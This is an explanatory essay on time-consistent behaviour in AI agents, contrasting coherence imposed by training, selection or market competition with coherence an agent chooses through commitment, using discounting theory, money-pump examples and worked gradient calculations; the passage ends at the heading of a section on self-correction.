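# Time-consistent behavior in AI: imposed by training or chosen by the agent

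## Time-inconsistent choice and the two ways it can be removed

An agent is time-inconsistent when it makes a plan and later, having learned nothing new, prefers to break it. For example, someone might resolve on Sunday to start a diet on Monday, then on Monday prefer to start on Tuesday. A time-consistent agent that learns nothing new still prefers its original plan. Economists have studied the difference since the 1950s, mostly to understand saving, addiction and procrastination. It matters to AI researchers because artificial agents also make plans that stretch over many steps, and because some well-known arguments about the risks of advanced AI rely on the assumption that capable systems will be coherent. A coherent system's preferences or choices fit together as if it pursued one fixed goal, and time-consistency is one part of this.

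Time-inconsistent behavior can disappear in two ways. A process outside the agent, such as training, can remove the patterns of behavior that lose value. Or the agent can foresee its own later choices and bind or rewrite itself so that those choices match what it wants now. An observer may see the same steady behavior in both cases, but the theory of discounting shows why the two processes need different conditions to work and can leave the agent with different goals.

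### Discounting and the reversal of a preference

Discounting a reward means giving it less weight the longer the agent must wait for it, and a discount function assigns a weight to each delay. In exponential discounting, the usual choice in economics and machine learning, each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor δ, a number between zero and one, so a reward t steps away has weight δ^t. At δ = 0.9, a payment of 100 two days from now is worth 81 today. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this form in 1937 and called his own assumptions arbitrary, but Lattimore and Hutter (2011) point out in *Time Consistent Discounting* that it keeps the sum of an endless stream of rewards finite and suits an agent with a fixed chance of dying at every step.

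Lattimore and Hutter cite the finding that many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days but, thirty days later, prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow. Hyperbolic discounting reproduces this pattern. In its simplest form, it gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1+t). The first day of waiting therefore removes half of a reward's value, the second removes a third of what is left, and the third a quarter of the remainder. An agent that discounts this way is impatient about the near future and fairly patient about the distant future, so its preferences can reverse as distant dates draw near.

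In *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy give the example of an agent with the weights 1/(1+t) that must choose on Tuesday between 16 that day and 30 on Wednesday. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical system with abilities as broad as a person's.) On Monday, the agent can already think about this choice.

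| Day | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | the 30 |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | the 16 |

On Monday the hyperbolic agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday it takes the 16, although the payments are the same and it has learned nothing. An exponential discounter never reverses its preference in this way. With δ = 1/2, it values the 16 at 16 and the 30 at 15 on Tuesday, as the hyperbolic agent does, but it already preferred the 16 on Monday, by 8 to 7.5. With δ = 0.9, it prefers the 30 on both days.

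Miller and Yampolskiy stress that the hyperbolic agent is rational in the economists' sense, because on each day it can rank all its options without contradiction and it picks the one it ranks highest. The agent on Monday disagrees with the agent on Tuesday, much as two people might.

### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent when offered, that leaves the agent worse off than if it had refused them all. Miller and Yampolskiy's example has no trader, but adding one is enough to create a money pump.

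Suppose the agent holds a claim to the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday a trader offers to exchange it for the 30 on Wednesday, for a fee of 1.50. The exchange is worth 10 − 8 = 2 to the agent, so it pays. On Tuesday the trader offers to reverse the exchange for 0.50. The agent now values the 16 at 1 more than the 30, so it pays again. It ends with its original claim to the 16 and has paid 2 in fees. The agent would accept any fee below 2 on Monday and any fee below 1 on Tuesday, so the trader could take almost 3 in total.

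A hyperbolic discounter loses only once on each pair of dated payments, so the trader needs a new pair to continue. The more familiar money pump, which relies on circular preferences, can run repeatedly on the same goods. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a page by a research organisation that studies the likely effects of AI, describes an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent will pay a little for each swap until it is back where it started, and can then go round again. Real exploitation of hyperbolic discounters also seems scarce. In *Does Hyperbolic Discounting Really Exist?*, an online essay, the writer finds it odd that such a widespread bias leads to so little money-pumping, and considers even the dieting and gambling industries fairly small.

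One possible reason is that people foresee their own reversals. Economists distinguish a naive agent, which wrongly expects to keep its plans, from a sophisticated agent, which predicts that it will break them. The naive agent falls for the pump as described. It pays the 1.50 on Monday because it believes it is buying the 30. On Tuesday it changes its mind, which surprises it only if it has kept a record.

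The sophisticated agent reasons backward from Tuesday. It knows that if it buys the claim to the 30, it will pay 0.50 on Tuesday to swap it back for the 16. Monday's offer therefore amounts to paying 1.50 now for 15.50 on Tuesday, which is worth 7.75 − 1.50 = 6.25 on Monday, against 8 for keeping the 16. The agent refuses, and the trader earns nothing. But the agent's preferences are still time-inconsistent, so it does not get the 30, which on Monday it prefers to the 16.

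The sophisticated agent could do better with a commitment device, an arrangement made now that removes or penalizes an option the agent expects to be tempted by later. If the trader sold a claim to the 30 that nobody could exchange or cancel, the agent would pay up to 2 for it on Monday. On Tuesday it would regret the purchase by 1 but be unable to undo it. The economist Robert Strotz began the modern study of the subject with this kind of case in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). He called the use of such devices the strategy of precommitment and said he used a mild form of it himself. He had his university pay his salary over twelve months instead of nine, although this meant giving up interest he could have used. For cases where no device is available, he described the strategy of consistent planning, in which the agent looks for the best plan among those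 it will actually follow. The sophisticated agent does this when it refuses the trader on Monday.

Foresight without a commitment device can make things worse. Add to the example a third option, 9 on Monday itself. The naive agent declines it because it expects to collect the 30, worth 10 on Monday, but on Tuesday it gives in and takes the 16. The sophisticated agent knows that if it waits it will take the 16 on Tuesday, worth only 8 on Monday, so it takes the 9 at once. This is the correct choice by Monday's weights, but it leaves the agent with the least money. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found the same effect in a general model of people who must do something exactly once. Sophistication makes people procrastinate less over unpleasant tasks but makes them more likely to take pleasant things too soon. When rewards are immediate, a small bias toward the present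 can severely harm only sophisticated people.

### Which discount functions are time-consistent

Strotz proved that, among discount functions whose weights depend only on delay, only exponential ones make an agent time-consistent. A short version of the argument compares a reward X in s days with a larger reward Y one day later. If λ(s) is the weight of a reward s days away, the agent prefers Y whenever λ(s+1) × Y is greater than λ(s) × X. For given X and Y, the choice depends only on the ratio λ(s+1)/λ(s), and s gets smaller as the two days approach.

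If the ratio is the same at every delay, the agent never changes its answer. If the ratio differs between two delays, someone can choose X and Y so that X/Y falls between the two ratios, and the agent will give one answer from far away and the opposite from close by. The hyperbolic agent's ratio is 2/3 on Monday and 1/2 on Tuesday, and 16/30, or about 0.53, lies between them. A time-consistent agent must therefore have a constant ratio, k. A reward available now has weight 1, so a reward one day away has weight k, two days away k × k, and t days away k^t. This is exponential discounting.

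Strotz modeled a consumer in continuous time who spreads a fixed stock of goods over a period. Along the consumer's best plan, the weights fall at the same proportional rate as the value of one more unit of consumption rises. When the consumer reconsiders at a later date, the weights start again from that date. The old plan remains best at every later date only if the weights fall at the same proportional rate at every delay. Strotz called this the harmony case and gave no reason to think that people are born with such weights.

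*A New Class of Problems in the Calculus of Variations* (2015) notes that a group of time-consistent people need not be time-consistent as a group. For example, if two people discount exponentially, one with δ = 0.9 and the other with δ = 0.5, and they decide by averaging their weights, their joint weight is 0.70 for a reward one day away and 0.53 for a reward two days away. The first day of delay multiplies the weight by 0.70 and the second by about 0.76, so the pair is more patient about distant days than about near ones, like the hyperbolic agent.

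Weights that depend on the date itself, rather than on delay, need not cause reversals. Strotz gave the example of champagne on September 26, his birthday. If he cares more about that day because of what day it is, the extra weight stays the same as the day comes closer, so his preference does not reverse. Lattimore and Hutter proved a more general theorem for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that collect reward. They let the agent use a different set of weights at every age, and proved that it is time-consistent exactly when, at each age, its weights for the dates still ahead are a constant multiple of the weights it gave those dates at the start. Multiplying every weight by the same number changes no comparison between plans. Any other change alters the relative weight of some two dates, and the agent will reverse its preference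 between some pair of rewards on those dates. Strotz's result is the special case in which weights depend on delay alone.

Under the theorem, many agents that do not discount exponentially are still time-consistent. An agent that cares equally about every step up to a fixed final date, and not at all about later steps, is time-consistent, but one that always cares about only the next ten steps is not, because its final date keeps moving. Power discounting is also time-consistent when a reward at time t, counted from the agent's birth, has the weight t^−β for some β above 1. This curve has the same general shape as the hyperbolic one, and the agent grows more patient with age, but it never reverses a preference, because each weight depends on a fixed date and not on the distance from the present. Miller and Yampolskiy's proposal for a self-modifying AI, discussed in a later section, also relies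 on tying weights to fixed dates.

Lattimore and Hutter also show how much an agent can lose through inconsistency. Their agent can collect a single reward whenever it likes, and the reward grows the longer it waits, from 1/2 at the first step to 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third, and so on. The agent cares only about the present step and the next. At the first step it can take 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the second step it can take 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and receives nothing. An exponential discounter would pick a step, wait until then and collect the reward.

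A sophisticated version of the shortsighted agent avoids the trap by treating its later selves as other players in a game. If it expects to collect at the second step, it is worth waiting at the first. It will collect at the second step if it expects to wait at the third, because a reward at the fourth lies beyond its horizon. Lattimore and Hutter proved that, under their assumptions, there is always a plan from which no later self wants to depart. They also found that there may be several such plans with different payoffs and no obvious way for the selves to settle on one. They count this as a reason to avoid inconsistent discount functions. They also proved that the loss from inconsistency has an upper limit, which grows with the differences between the weights the agent uses at successive ages, so rounding errors in an exponential discounter do little damage.

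### Inconsistency that does not show

An agent can have an inconsistent discount function and never act inconsistently. Suppose the Wednesday payment varies in the example with 16 on Tuesday. On Monday the agent prefers to wait if a third of that payment is more than 8, so the payment must be more than 24. On Tuesday it prefers not to wait if half of the payment is less than 16, so the payment must be less than 32. Its preference therefore reverses only when the payment is between 24 and 32. If offered 40, it plans to wait and does so, and if offered 20, it never plans to wait. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that game-playing programs benefit from this. Many look a fixed number of moves ahead, which is an inconsistent way to plan, but this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely, presumably because few games offer rewards that produce a reversal.

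Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, tested for time-inconsistent choice in AIXIjs, a simulator that runs in a web browser. Their planner had a perfect model of its environment. At every step it could take a reward of 4 at once, or take another action that gave nothing for five steps in a row and 1000 on the sixth. It acted for 200 steps, planning ten steps ahead by sampling possible futures. The discount function was hyperbolic, giving a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+κt), and the researchers tried eleven values of the steepness κ, from 1.0 to 3.0.

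The planner acted inconsistently at only one of the eleven values, 1.8. There it planned, at every step, to take the small reward once more and then set off for the large one, but it never set off. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating", and it earned 792, while a patient policy earned 33,000. They recorded no inconsistent action at the other ten values or in any run with exponential or power discounting.

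There is little reason to trust the figure of 1.8. A larger κ means steeper discounting and should make the planner less patient, yet Lamont and colleagues report that it became patient above 1.8. Their formula also doesn't predict procrastination at 1.8. Setting off at once is worth 1000/(1 + 5 × 1.8) = 100, while taking the 4 first and then setting off is worth about 89, so the planner should have left immediately. The program may have computed something slightly different from the formula. Their test also compared each action only with the plan from one step earlier, which could miss slower changes of mind. Still, the pattern matches the arithmetic of the 16 and the 30, where the reversal also appears only within a narrow range. Consistent behavior in a handful of situations is therefore weak evidence of consistent preferences, and a process that evaluates only behavior may leave an inconsistent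 discount function in place.

### Imposed and chosen coherence

Coherence arguments use money pumps and similar devices to show that an agent whose preferences do not fit together can lose things it values for no gain. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) lists three ways such losses could make agents more coherent. The agent may have an incentive to reform its own preferences. The processes that produce the agent, whether deliberate design or selection for success, may have an incentive to make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may have a competitive advantage over incoherent ones. Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, wrote the piece in March 2021 in reply to Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who doubts that coherence arguments make goal-directed AI likely. She discusses only self-reform, and expects the other two routes to be similar, "though I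 haven't thought them through".

Self-reform may not be similar to design, selection and competition, because an agent reforms itself by its own standards, while the other three act from outside. A designer can give a system an exponential discount function without the system's knowledge. A training procedure can favor whatever behavior scores well, whether or not the system could explain why the alternative scores badly. Competition need not change any individual agent, since a market or an ecosystem can fill up with coherent agents as the incoherent ones go bankrupt or die out.

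Imposed coherence results when an outside process (training, selection, redesign or competition) removes behavior that scores badly by that process's standard. An agent can also produce coherence itself, called chosen coherence, by foreseeing its later choices and binding or rewriting itself to fit its own present standard.

AI Impacts lists four conditions for an entity to reform itself. It must be able to detect the flaw in its preferences, the realistic chance of loss must be large enough to make the problem a priority, the prospect of loss must move it to become coherent, and it must be able to alter its preferences. The naive agent in the pump does not detect the flaw. The sophisticated agent does, but may be unable to alter its preferences. When an outside party such as the agent's creator does the reforming, that party needs these abilities and the agent does not. AI Impacts adds that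 a creator may not care about coherence for its own sake. The creator wants the agent to share its preferences, which may also make the agent coherent.

The two processes can therefore produce agents that are equally time-consistent but want different things. Suppose a trainer scores the hyperbolic agent by the total money it collects, with no discounting. If training succeeds, the agent learns to wait for the 30. Now suppose instead that nobody trains the agent, and on Monday it permanently fixes its weights for Tuesday and Wednesday at 1/2 and 1/3. It will also wait for the 30. But if the choice is between 16 on Tuesday and 20 on Wednesday, the trained agent waits for the 20, while the self-bound agent takes the 16, because by Monday's weights the 16 is worth 8 and the 20 is worth 6.67. Both agents keep their plans from one day to the next, but the trained agent follows the trainer's standard,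 while the self-bound agent follows the preferences it happened to have on Monday.

Outside pressure can also change people's habits without changing their tastes. Strotz supposed that most people are born with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and society teach them to plan as if they discounted at a constant rate. In some people, he thought, this training changes their tastes, and they reach the harmony case. Others learn only to behave consistently, and their original discount function still shows in what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances". Both groups become consistent through an outside process, but only people in the second would still use a commitment device if one were available.

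Some cases are hard to classify. George Ainslie reports that pigeons and rats can learn to use commitment devices that do nothing except stop them from reversing a choice later. This looks like chosen coherence, because the animal binds itself. But the animal learned to do this in an experiment, from rewards that followed the binding, and it may not foresee what it would otherwise do a few seconds later. If the rewards produced the habit and the animal foresees nothing, the coherence is imposed, even though the animal operates the device itself.

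## The case that training removes time-inconsistent behavior

The best-known argument that outside pressure makes agents coherent comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI. He made it in *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, a 2015 entry on Arbital, a reference website that covers AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that do what people want. Yudkowsky claims that optimization, if strong and general enough, will remove losses that are easy to notice, whether or not anyone is trying to make the agent rational.

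### Losses that are cheap to notice

Yudkowsky starts from the link between incoherent preferences and wasteful behavior. One of his examples is a two-stage variant of the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Suppose someone with both preferences holds the 10% chance of $1 million and pays a cent to exchange it for the 9% chance of $5 million. The organizer then rolls two ten-sided dice in turn, and the person can win only if the first shows a 9. If it does, the person now faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and pays another cent to switch back. Whatever the dice show, they would have done better to keep the original gamble and their money. The person could have predicted this change of mind, although it is not time-inconsistency in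 the strict sense, because the first die gives them new information.

An optimizing process can act on such waste without a theory of rationality. The person may notice the missing cents, and the programmers of an AI system may not want it to spend their money only to end up where it started. In reinforcement learning, a policy (the rule that determines what a system does in each situation) collects more reward if it skips the wasted payments, so training strengthens it. Under natural selection, an organism with such a policy would leave more descendants. Yudkowsky expects all these pressures to work against the incoherent behavior, other things being equal, as long as the better alternative takes little computation to find.

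He argues that if an incoherence is simple enough for a person to foresee and harmful enough to the agent's goals to matter, then the process that produced the agent, or the agent itself, should also have been able to find and remove it. He doesn't expect perfect coherence, which would take more computation than any real agent has. Arbital's companion entry, *Relevant powerful agents will be highly optimized*, explains why he expects the condition "sufficiently optimized" to hold. The practical ways of building a very capable agent involve heavy optimization, and an agent that avoided this would probably optimize itself.

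Yudkowsky concedes several exceptions. Some kind of optimization might produce a highly capable agent but reliably fail to remove one form of incoherence, although the agent's own attempts to improve itself would then have to fail to remove it too. Some incoherence may do no damage and so not be worth even a little computation to remove. The range of possible minds is large, so the argument probably doesn't apply to some designs. An undiscovered decision theory could be better than the standard one yet look incoherent under it. Someone might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a great deal of hardware, and then prevent it from modifying itself or building other agents. Because of these gaps, Arbital advises developers not to let a system's safety depend on its becoming coherent.

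### One fixed score and a kept plan

Yudkowsky's entry does not distinguish between the agent's efforts to correct itself and optimization from outside. In reinforcement learning, outside optimization alone can remove time-inconsistent behavior, and a short derivation shows why.

A trainer lets a system act for T steps and records the rewards r_1 to r_T. The return is the total score, G = w_1 × r_1 + … + w_T × r_T, where the weight for each step stays fixed throughout the run. At any step k, the earlier rewards are already in the total and can no longer change, so the continuation that gives the highest total is also the one that gives the highest weighted sum from step k onward. The plan that is best by G on Monday is therefore still best by G on Tuesday.

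The same reasoning applies to the policy that training selects. Suppose the policy with the highest average return reaches some situation with probability q, and from there earns g less than the best continuation would. Switching to the best continuation in that situation would raise its average return by q × g, which contradicts the assumption that it already had the highest. So the best policy also follows a best continuation from every situation it reaches. If q is zero, switching gains nothing, so the argument doesn't constrain what the policy does in situations it never reaches.

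In the simplest form of imposed coherence, the selected policy carries out the plan that scored best at the start, but it need not contain a plan. It could be a table with one entry for each situation. The policy does not predict its later choices, and no preference inside it has to change, because training already compared the plans using the trainer's weights.

The derivation agrees with Lattimore and Hutter's theorem that an agent keeps its plans if and only if its later weights are scaled copies of its first ones. A return with fixed weights always meets that condition, even if the weights are not exponential. If a trainer scores every run by Monday's hyperbolic weights, then on Tuesday the best policy still waits for the 30. Trainers can also leave out discounting. Lattimore and Hutter mention the view that an explicit discount function is unnecessary because the environment can already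 contain the reasons to hurry, such as the risk that a delayed reward never comes.

A run that may end at any moment is an environment of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) develops a method for training with general discount functions, partly for tasks whose end time follows a known distribution. Suppose that half of all runs end after the first step, and that a tenth of the surviving runs end after each later step. At the start, rewards at the first four steps have the weights 1, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.405, a curve that drops steeply and then flattens like the hyperbolic one. For a system that survives the first step, the remaining weights are divided by 0.5 and become 1, 0.9 and 0.81. The system now seems more patient, but it ranks any two later rewards as it did at the start. It would abandon its plans only if it applied the original weights afresh at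 every step.

### How strongly training corrects a choice

The derivation describes the best policy but does not cover how quickly training finds it. The choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday is small enough to work through.

Suppose that a learner waits with probability p and otherwise takes the 16. Training adjusts a single number, the logit θ, where p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). A logit of zero gives p = 0.5, and a large negative logit gives p close to zero. If the trainer counts both days equally, the average return is 30p + 16(1 − p) = 16 + 14p. Its gradient, the rate at which it rises with the logit, is 14p(1 − p). Training moves the logit in proportion to this gradient.

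If the trainer counts only the reward that arrives on Tuesday, the average return is 16(1 − p) and the gradient is −16p(1 − p), so training makes the learner less likely to wait.

| Probability of waiting | Gradient when both days count | Gradient when only Tuesday counts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 1.26 | −1.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0014 | −0.0016 |

The same loss of 14 produces a correction 25 times smaller at p = 0.01 than at p = 0.5, because the learner has to try waiting to discover that it brings a larger reward. In the simplest training algorithm, each run in which the learner waits raises the logit in proportion to (1 − p) × 30, and each run in which it takes the 16 lowers the logit in proportion to p × 16. At p = 0.01, a hundred runs contain on average one wait, which adds 29.7, and 99 runs in which it takes the 16, which together subtract about 15.8.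 The net effect is 13.9, or 0.14 per run.

These differences add up over training. If each update moves the logit by a tenth of the average gradient, the learner needs about 80 updates to go from waiting 1% of the time to waiting half the time. Starting from 0.01%, it needs about 7,200. At that starting rate, a training session of a thousand runs has a 90% chance of containing no waits, in which case every run would reinforce taking the 16.

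This kind of training quickly makes broken plans uncommon but takes much longer to make them very rare, because the gradient is as small at p = 0.99 as at p = 0.01. The learner goes from waiting half the time to waiting 99% of the time in about 80 updates, but needs about 7,100 more to reach 99.99%.

Yudkowsky's phrase about cheaply detectable losses can therefore be made more exact. The size of the correction depends on how large a loss the mistake causes and on how often the learner tries both the mistake and its alternative. A mistake that causes a large loss can persist if the learner never tries the better action, and a common mistake can persist if the loss is very small. The exploration methods used in real training make the learner more likely to discover the better action, but the correction still depends on trying it.

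### Situations that training never presents

The trader who sold the hyperbolic agent a claim to the 30 and then reversed the sale collected 2 in fees. If a learner has a separate logit for accepting each of these offers, and no trader appears in training, the offers never affect the return. The gradient on both logits is then zero, so training doesn't change how the learner would respond to the offers.

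Modern systems use neural networks rather than storing a separate number for each situation. The same parameters affect behavior in many situations, so training on one choice also changes others. Yudkowsky relies on this in a written dialogue from September 2021 with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was less pessimistic about alignment. They discuss whether training on one kind of task produces abilities that nobody trained for. Yudkowsky compares this to a system that learns to drive red cars. The patterns that training finds for red cars would be very close to those needed for blue ones, so the system would also learn to drive blue cars, whether or not the trainer wants it to.

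The same could be true of resistance to money pumps. A system that learns from thousands of varied choices to end up with the most money would probably prefer the 30 on both days. It would buy the claim on Monday and refuse to sell it back on Tuesday, even if it had never met a trader. But the comparison is about ability. Yudkowsky allows that someone might try to build a system that can drive blue cars but refuses to. Likewise, a system could be able to work out that two trades together lose money and still accept each one when offered. The transfer of ability makes it more likely that the behavior carries over, but how much more likely is an empirical question.

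Much depends on what the network has learned. In the same dialogue, Yudkowsky described GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, as an interaction between many memorized shallow patterns, and as very unlike anything natural selection built. Ngo argued that if training differs systematically from evolution, AI systems could become more intelligent than people while being less goal-directed. A network of shallow patterns could learn to wait on Tuesdays without learning anything that helps it with traders.

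*Agency and Coherence*, an online post, adds that training usually lacks opponents. It describes an imaginary population of simple replicators, each with random reflexes that turn one situation into another. Some go in circles, changing their surroundings and then changing them back. Others never undo their own work, so they reach useful situations more often and leave more copies. At this stage, the incoherent replicators lose only when they happen to meet a situation that traps them. Once coherent replicators are common, they can seek out and exploit the incoherent ones, which increases the pressure toward coherence.

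Most machine-learning models, the author notes, train alone in a world where nothing tries to take anything from them. They are under only the milder pressure, although "if you train enough, even this gentler pressure will add up". The calculation with the two-action learner supports this for mistakes the learner actually makes in training. If a money pump never appears in training, more training on the same situations won't directly remove the behavior it would exploit, so removing that behavior depends on generalization.

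The post also quotes Yudkowsky's argument in the dialogue that local corrections can produce overall coherence. Someone who trades five apples on Monday for two oranges on Tuesday, and then the two oranges for four apples, has lost an apple. An outside optimizer that trains out many such losses makes the system's parts agree with one another, even though nothing inside the system checks that they all fit together. Yudkowsky compares this to arithmetic, where a person who follows the rules one step at a time reaches a true statement about numbers without checking it against every number.

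One commenter objected that coherence can slow an agent down. Suppose one agent never makes an incoherent move and takes 1 unit of time per step, while another makes an incoherent move on 1% of steps but takes only 0.99 units. The faster agent wins any race in which it makes no mistake, and its chance of making none stays above one half for up to 68 steps. Under a time limit, training can therefore favor the less coherent agent on short tasks and the more coherent one on long tasks. This fits Yudkowsky's condition that the better behavior must take little computation, but it also means that the length of the training tasks affects how coherent the trained agent is.

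### Scores that install inconsistency

Short tasks can also make a learner impulsive without making it time-inconsistent in the strict sense. If every training run ends on Tuesday night, the learner never receives the 30, so the gradient reflects only Tuesday's reward and training makes it take the 16. The learner cares only about the present day, so on Monday it has no preference about Tuesday's choice and no plan that it could later break.

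Inconsistency appears when the trainer's window covers part of the future and moves along with the learner. Lattimore and Hutter's shortsighted agent has a window like this, and in their endless example it postpones its reward forever. In a five-step version, the learner can stop once, for a reward of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 or 5/6 at steps one to five respectively. Suppose the trainer scores each action by the reward at that step and the next, and the learner keeps trying both stopping and continuing at every step.

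The outcome can be found by working backward from the fifth step, where the learner stops because nothing comes later. At the fourth it waits, since 5/6 is more than 4/5. At the third, waiting scores zero, because the learner will also wait at the fourth step and the reward at the fifth lies outside the window. So it stops there for 3/4. At the second step it waits for the 3/4, and at the first, waiting again scores zero, so it takes 1/2. This is the smallest of the five rewards, whereas scoring whole runs would have trained the learner to wait for the largest. The learned behavior resembles that of a sophisticated agent, although the learner foresees nothing. A naive agent with the same window would have done better here, because it would have put off the reward at each step and collected 5/6 at the last.

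Companies that build chatbots often ask people to rate or compare a system's answers, then train it to produce the answers they prefer. These raters' preferences may reverse over time, as people's preferences do in experiments. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) warns that researchers can model an agent with a hyperbolic discount function in more than one way, depending on how the agent treats its own later choices.

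Suppose that a system writes a plan on Monday and acts on Tuesday, and that a rater with hyperbolic weights judges each step as it happens. On Monday the rater values the plan to wait at 10 and the plan to take the 16 at 8, so the gradient on planning to wait is p(1 − p) × 2. On Tuesday the rater values waiting at 15 and taking the 16 at 16, so the gradient on actually waiting is p(1 − p) × −1. With enough training, the system always plans to wait and then takes the 16. Training has then maximized the rater's score at each step and produced the time-inconsistent behavior that arguments about optimization expect it to remove. A trainer could avoid this by asking for a single rating after Wednesday, or by having the rater judge the plan and the action together.

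No one knows how often this happens. In the experiments, people chose rewards for themselves, while someone who rates a chatbot's answer usually gives up nothing by preferring a slower result. Reversals also occur only within a narrow range of payments. Developers could build human discounting into a model on purpose, since *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* includes a method for estimating a person's discount function from their recorded decisions.

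### Rewards that punish maximizing

Coherence arguments usually conclude that an agent will come to maximize expected value, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, but a trainer may not want this. *Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) proposes training systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they would do. To make this workable, the agent estimates how seriously an act is likely to violate a duty and rounds the result, so that very small risks count as zero. Among acts that round to the same number, it picks the one with the highest expected value.

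Barrington describes two methods for training such a system. In one, the reward depends on the risk the system took as well as on the outcome. For example, a painkiller might cure a headache but have a 50% chance of killing the patient. An ordinary learner is rewarded for cures and heavily punished for deaths, and learns from the average. Barrington's trainer punishes the system for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers. In the other method, one module proposes acts and another blocks those that carry too much risk. The first module learns to attach no value to proposals that the second will block.

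An agent with these constraints violates a standard axiom of decision theory. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers, one of them loaded, at Amber. He has a duty not to kill but no duty to save lives. If the bullet is in the first chamber, pulling the trigger kills Amber and not pulling it lets many other people die. If the bullet is elsewhere, pulling only frightens her. Ronnie rounds the 1% risk of killing to zero, so he should pull if enough lives are at stake. But if he knew whether the bullet was in the first chamber, he would refuse to pull either way.

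Barrington argues that training won't remove this pattern. Coherence arguments rely on an agent losing reward when it fails to maximize the value of outcomes, but here the agent loses reward for taking forbidden risks. He reports no experiment, though he notes that a similar design with a blocking module has worked in limited settings.

He is right about the constraint, but a trader could still make money from Ronnie. Ronnie would pay a coin to change his decision from not pulling to pulling, and after learning where the bullet is he would pay another to change it back, just as the gambler did with the dice. If the trainer's score for the whole run includes the coins, refusing both trades scores higher than accepting both, because Ronnie doesn't pull the trigger either way. Training would therefore teach him to keep his coins but leave the constraint in place. The fixed return still produces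 behavior that is coherent by the trainer's score, though that score need not measure the value of outcomes.

### Competition as an outside pressure

In his lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018), the Harvard economist David Laibson describes two versions of the claim that markets weed out inconsistent agents. In the first, consumers with odd preferences go bankrupt through a series of losing trades, called a Dutch book or money pump, and stop mattering to the economy. In the second, such consumers must be rare because such trades are rare.

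In Laibson's example, a consumer owns 3 units of a good for day one, 2 for day two and 1 for day three. The value of consuming an amount is its logarithm, so each additional unit is worth less than the one before. On any day, the consumer gives each later day half the weight of the present. On day one they therefore want to consume equal amounts on days two and three, but on day two they want to consume twice as much that day as on day three. The consumer is naive, meaning they don't foresee this change on day one.

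| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A trader without rivals can set each price so that the consumer is just willing to accept. After two trades the consumer has less on every day than at the start, and the trader has gained about a third of a unit. When several traders compete, they offer better and better terms until none makes a profit. The consumer still changes their mind on day two, but ends up with exactly what they had at the start.

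Laibson and Yariv (2007) prove a general version in *Safety in Markets*. In a competitive market, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, whatever they believe about their own future behavior. The result requires that the value of consumption on one day does not depend on consumption on other days. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* notes that consumers whose tastes change are in general open to money pumps, and gives a different condition under which a market protects them.

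This complicates the story in *Agency and Coherence*, where coherent agents exploit incoherent ones. If many agents compete for the same victim, they bid away the profit, and the victim survives. The pressure from exploitation is strongest when a single agent can make offers that nobody else can match. An earlier version of *Safety in Markets* (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) found that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for people who are wrong about their own future behavior. Markets can then filter out these naive agents, but sophisticated agents with the same time-inconsistent preferences remain.

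Bankruptcy is also a poor test of consistency. A consumer with 6 units to spread over the three days at equal prices, the same valuation of consumption, and exponential weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/4 is perfectly time-consistent. This consumer uses 3.43 units on day one and has 2.57 left, while Laibson's inconsistent consumer has 3 left. A market that rewards agents for holding on to wealth favors patient agents, whether or not they keep their plans.

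Trade can leave an inconsistent consumer worse off even when the consumer is protected from Dutch books. In another of Laibson's examples, a sophisticated consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units to consume over three days and trades in a competitive market to 3, 2 and 1. By the preferences the consumer has on each of the three days, the original amounts were better. On day one the consumer would like to keep them, but knows that on day two they will trade away some of day three's consumption, so consuming 3 units at once is the best choice left. The total is 6 units before and after, so a test that looked only for lost wealth would find nothing to correct.

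Competing firms may have a reason to leave their customers' mistakes alone. In Laibson's example, a bank charges fees that naive customers don't anticipate. If an account costs the bank 100 a year to run and half the customers run up 60 in fees, competition pushes the price down to 70. Naive customers then pay 130, while sophisticated customers pay 70 and spend effort worth, say, 20 to avoid the fees. A rival that charges 100 with no hidden fees and explains how the first bank makes its money gains nothing, because the customers it educates can now use the first bank for 90, including the effort of avoiding the fees.

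## The case that an agent with foresight will correct itself

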